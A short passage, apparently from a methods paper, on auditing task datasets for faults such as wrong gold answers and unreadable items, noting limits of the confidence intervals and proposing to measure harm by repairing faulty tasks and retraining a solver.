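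These intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes that both readers make, such as overlooking the same ambiguity. They also don't measure how much each fault harms the solver. Since wrong gold calls do more damage than unreadable tasks, an audit should report a rate for each kind of fault as well as the total. To measure the harm, one can repair the faulty tasks and train a second solver on the corrected set, as Li and colleagues did with invalid mathematics questions.
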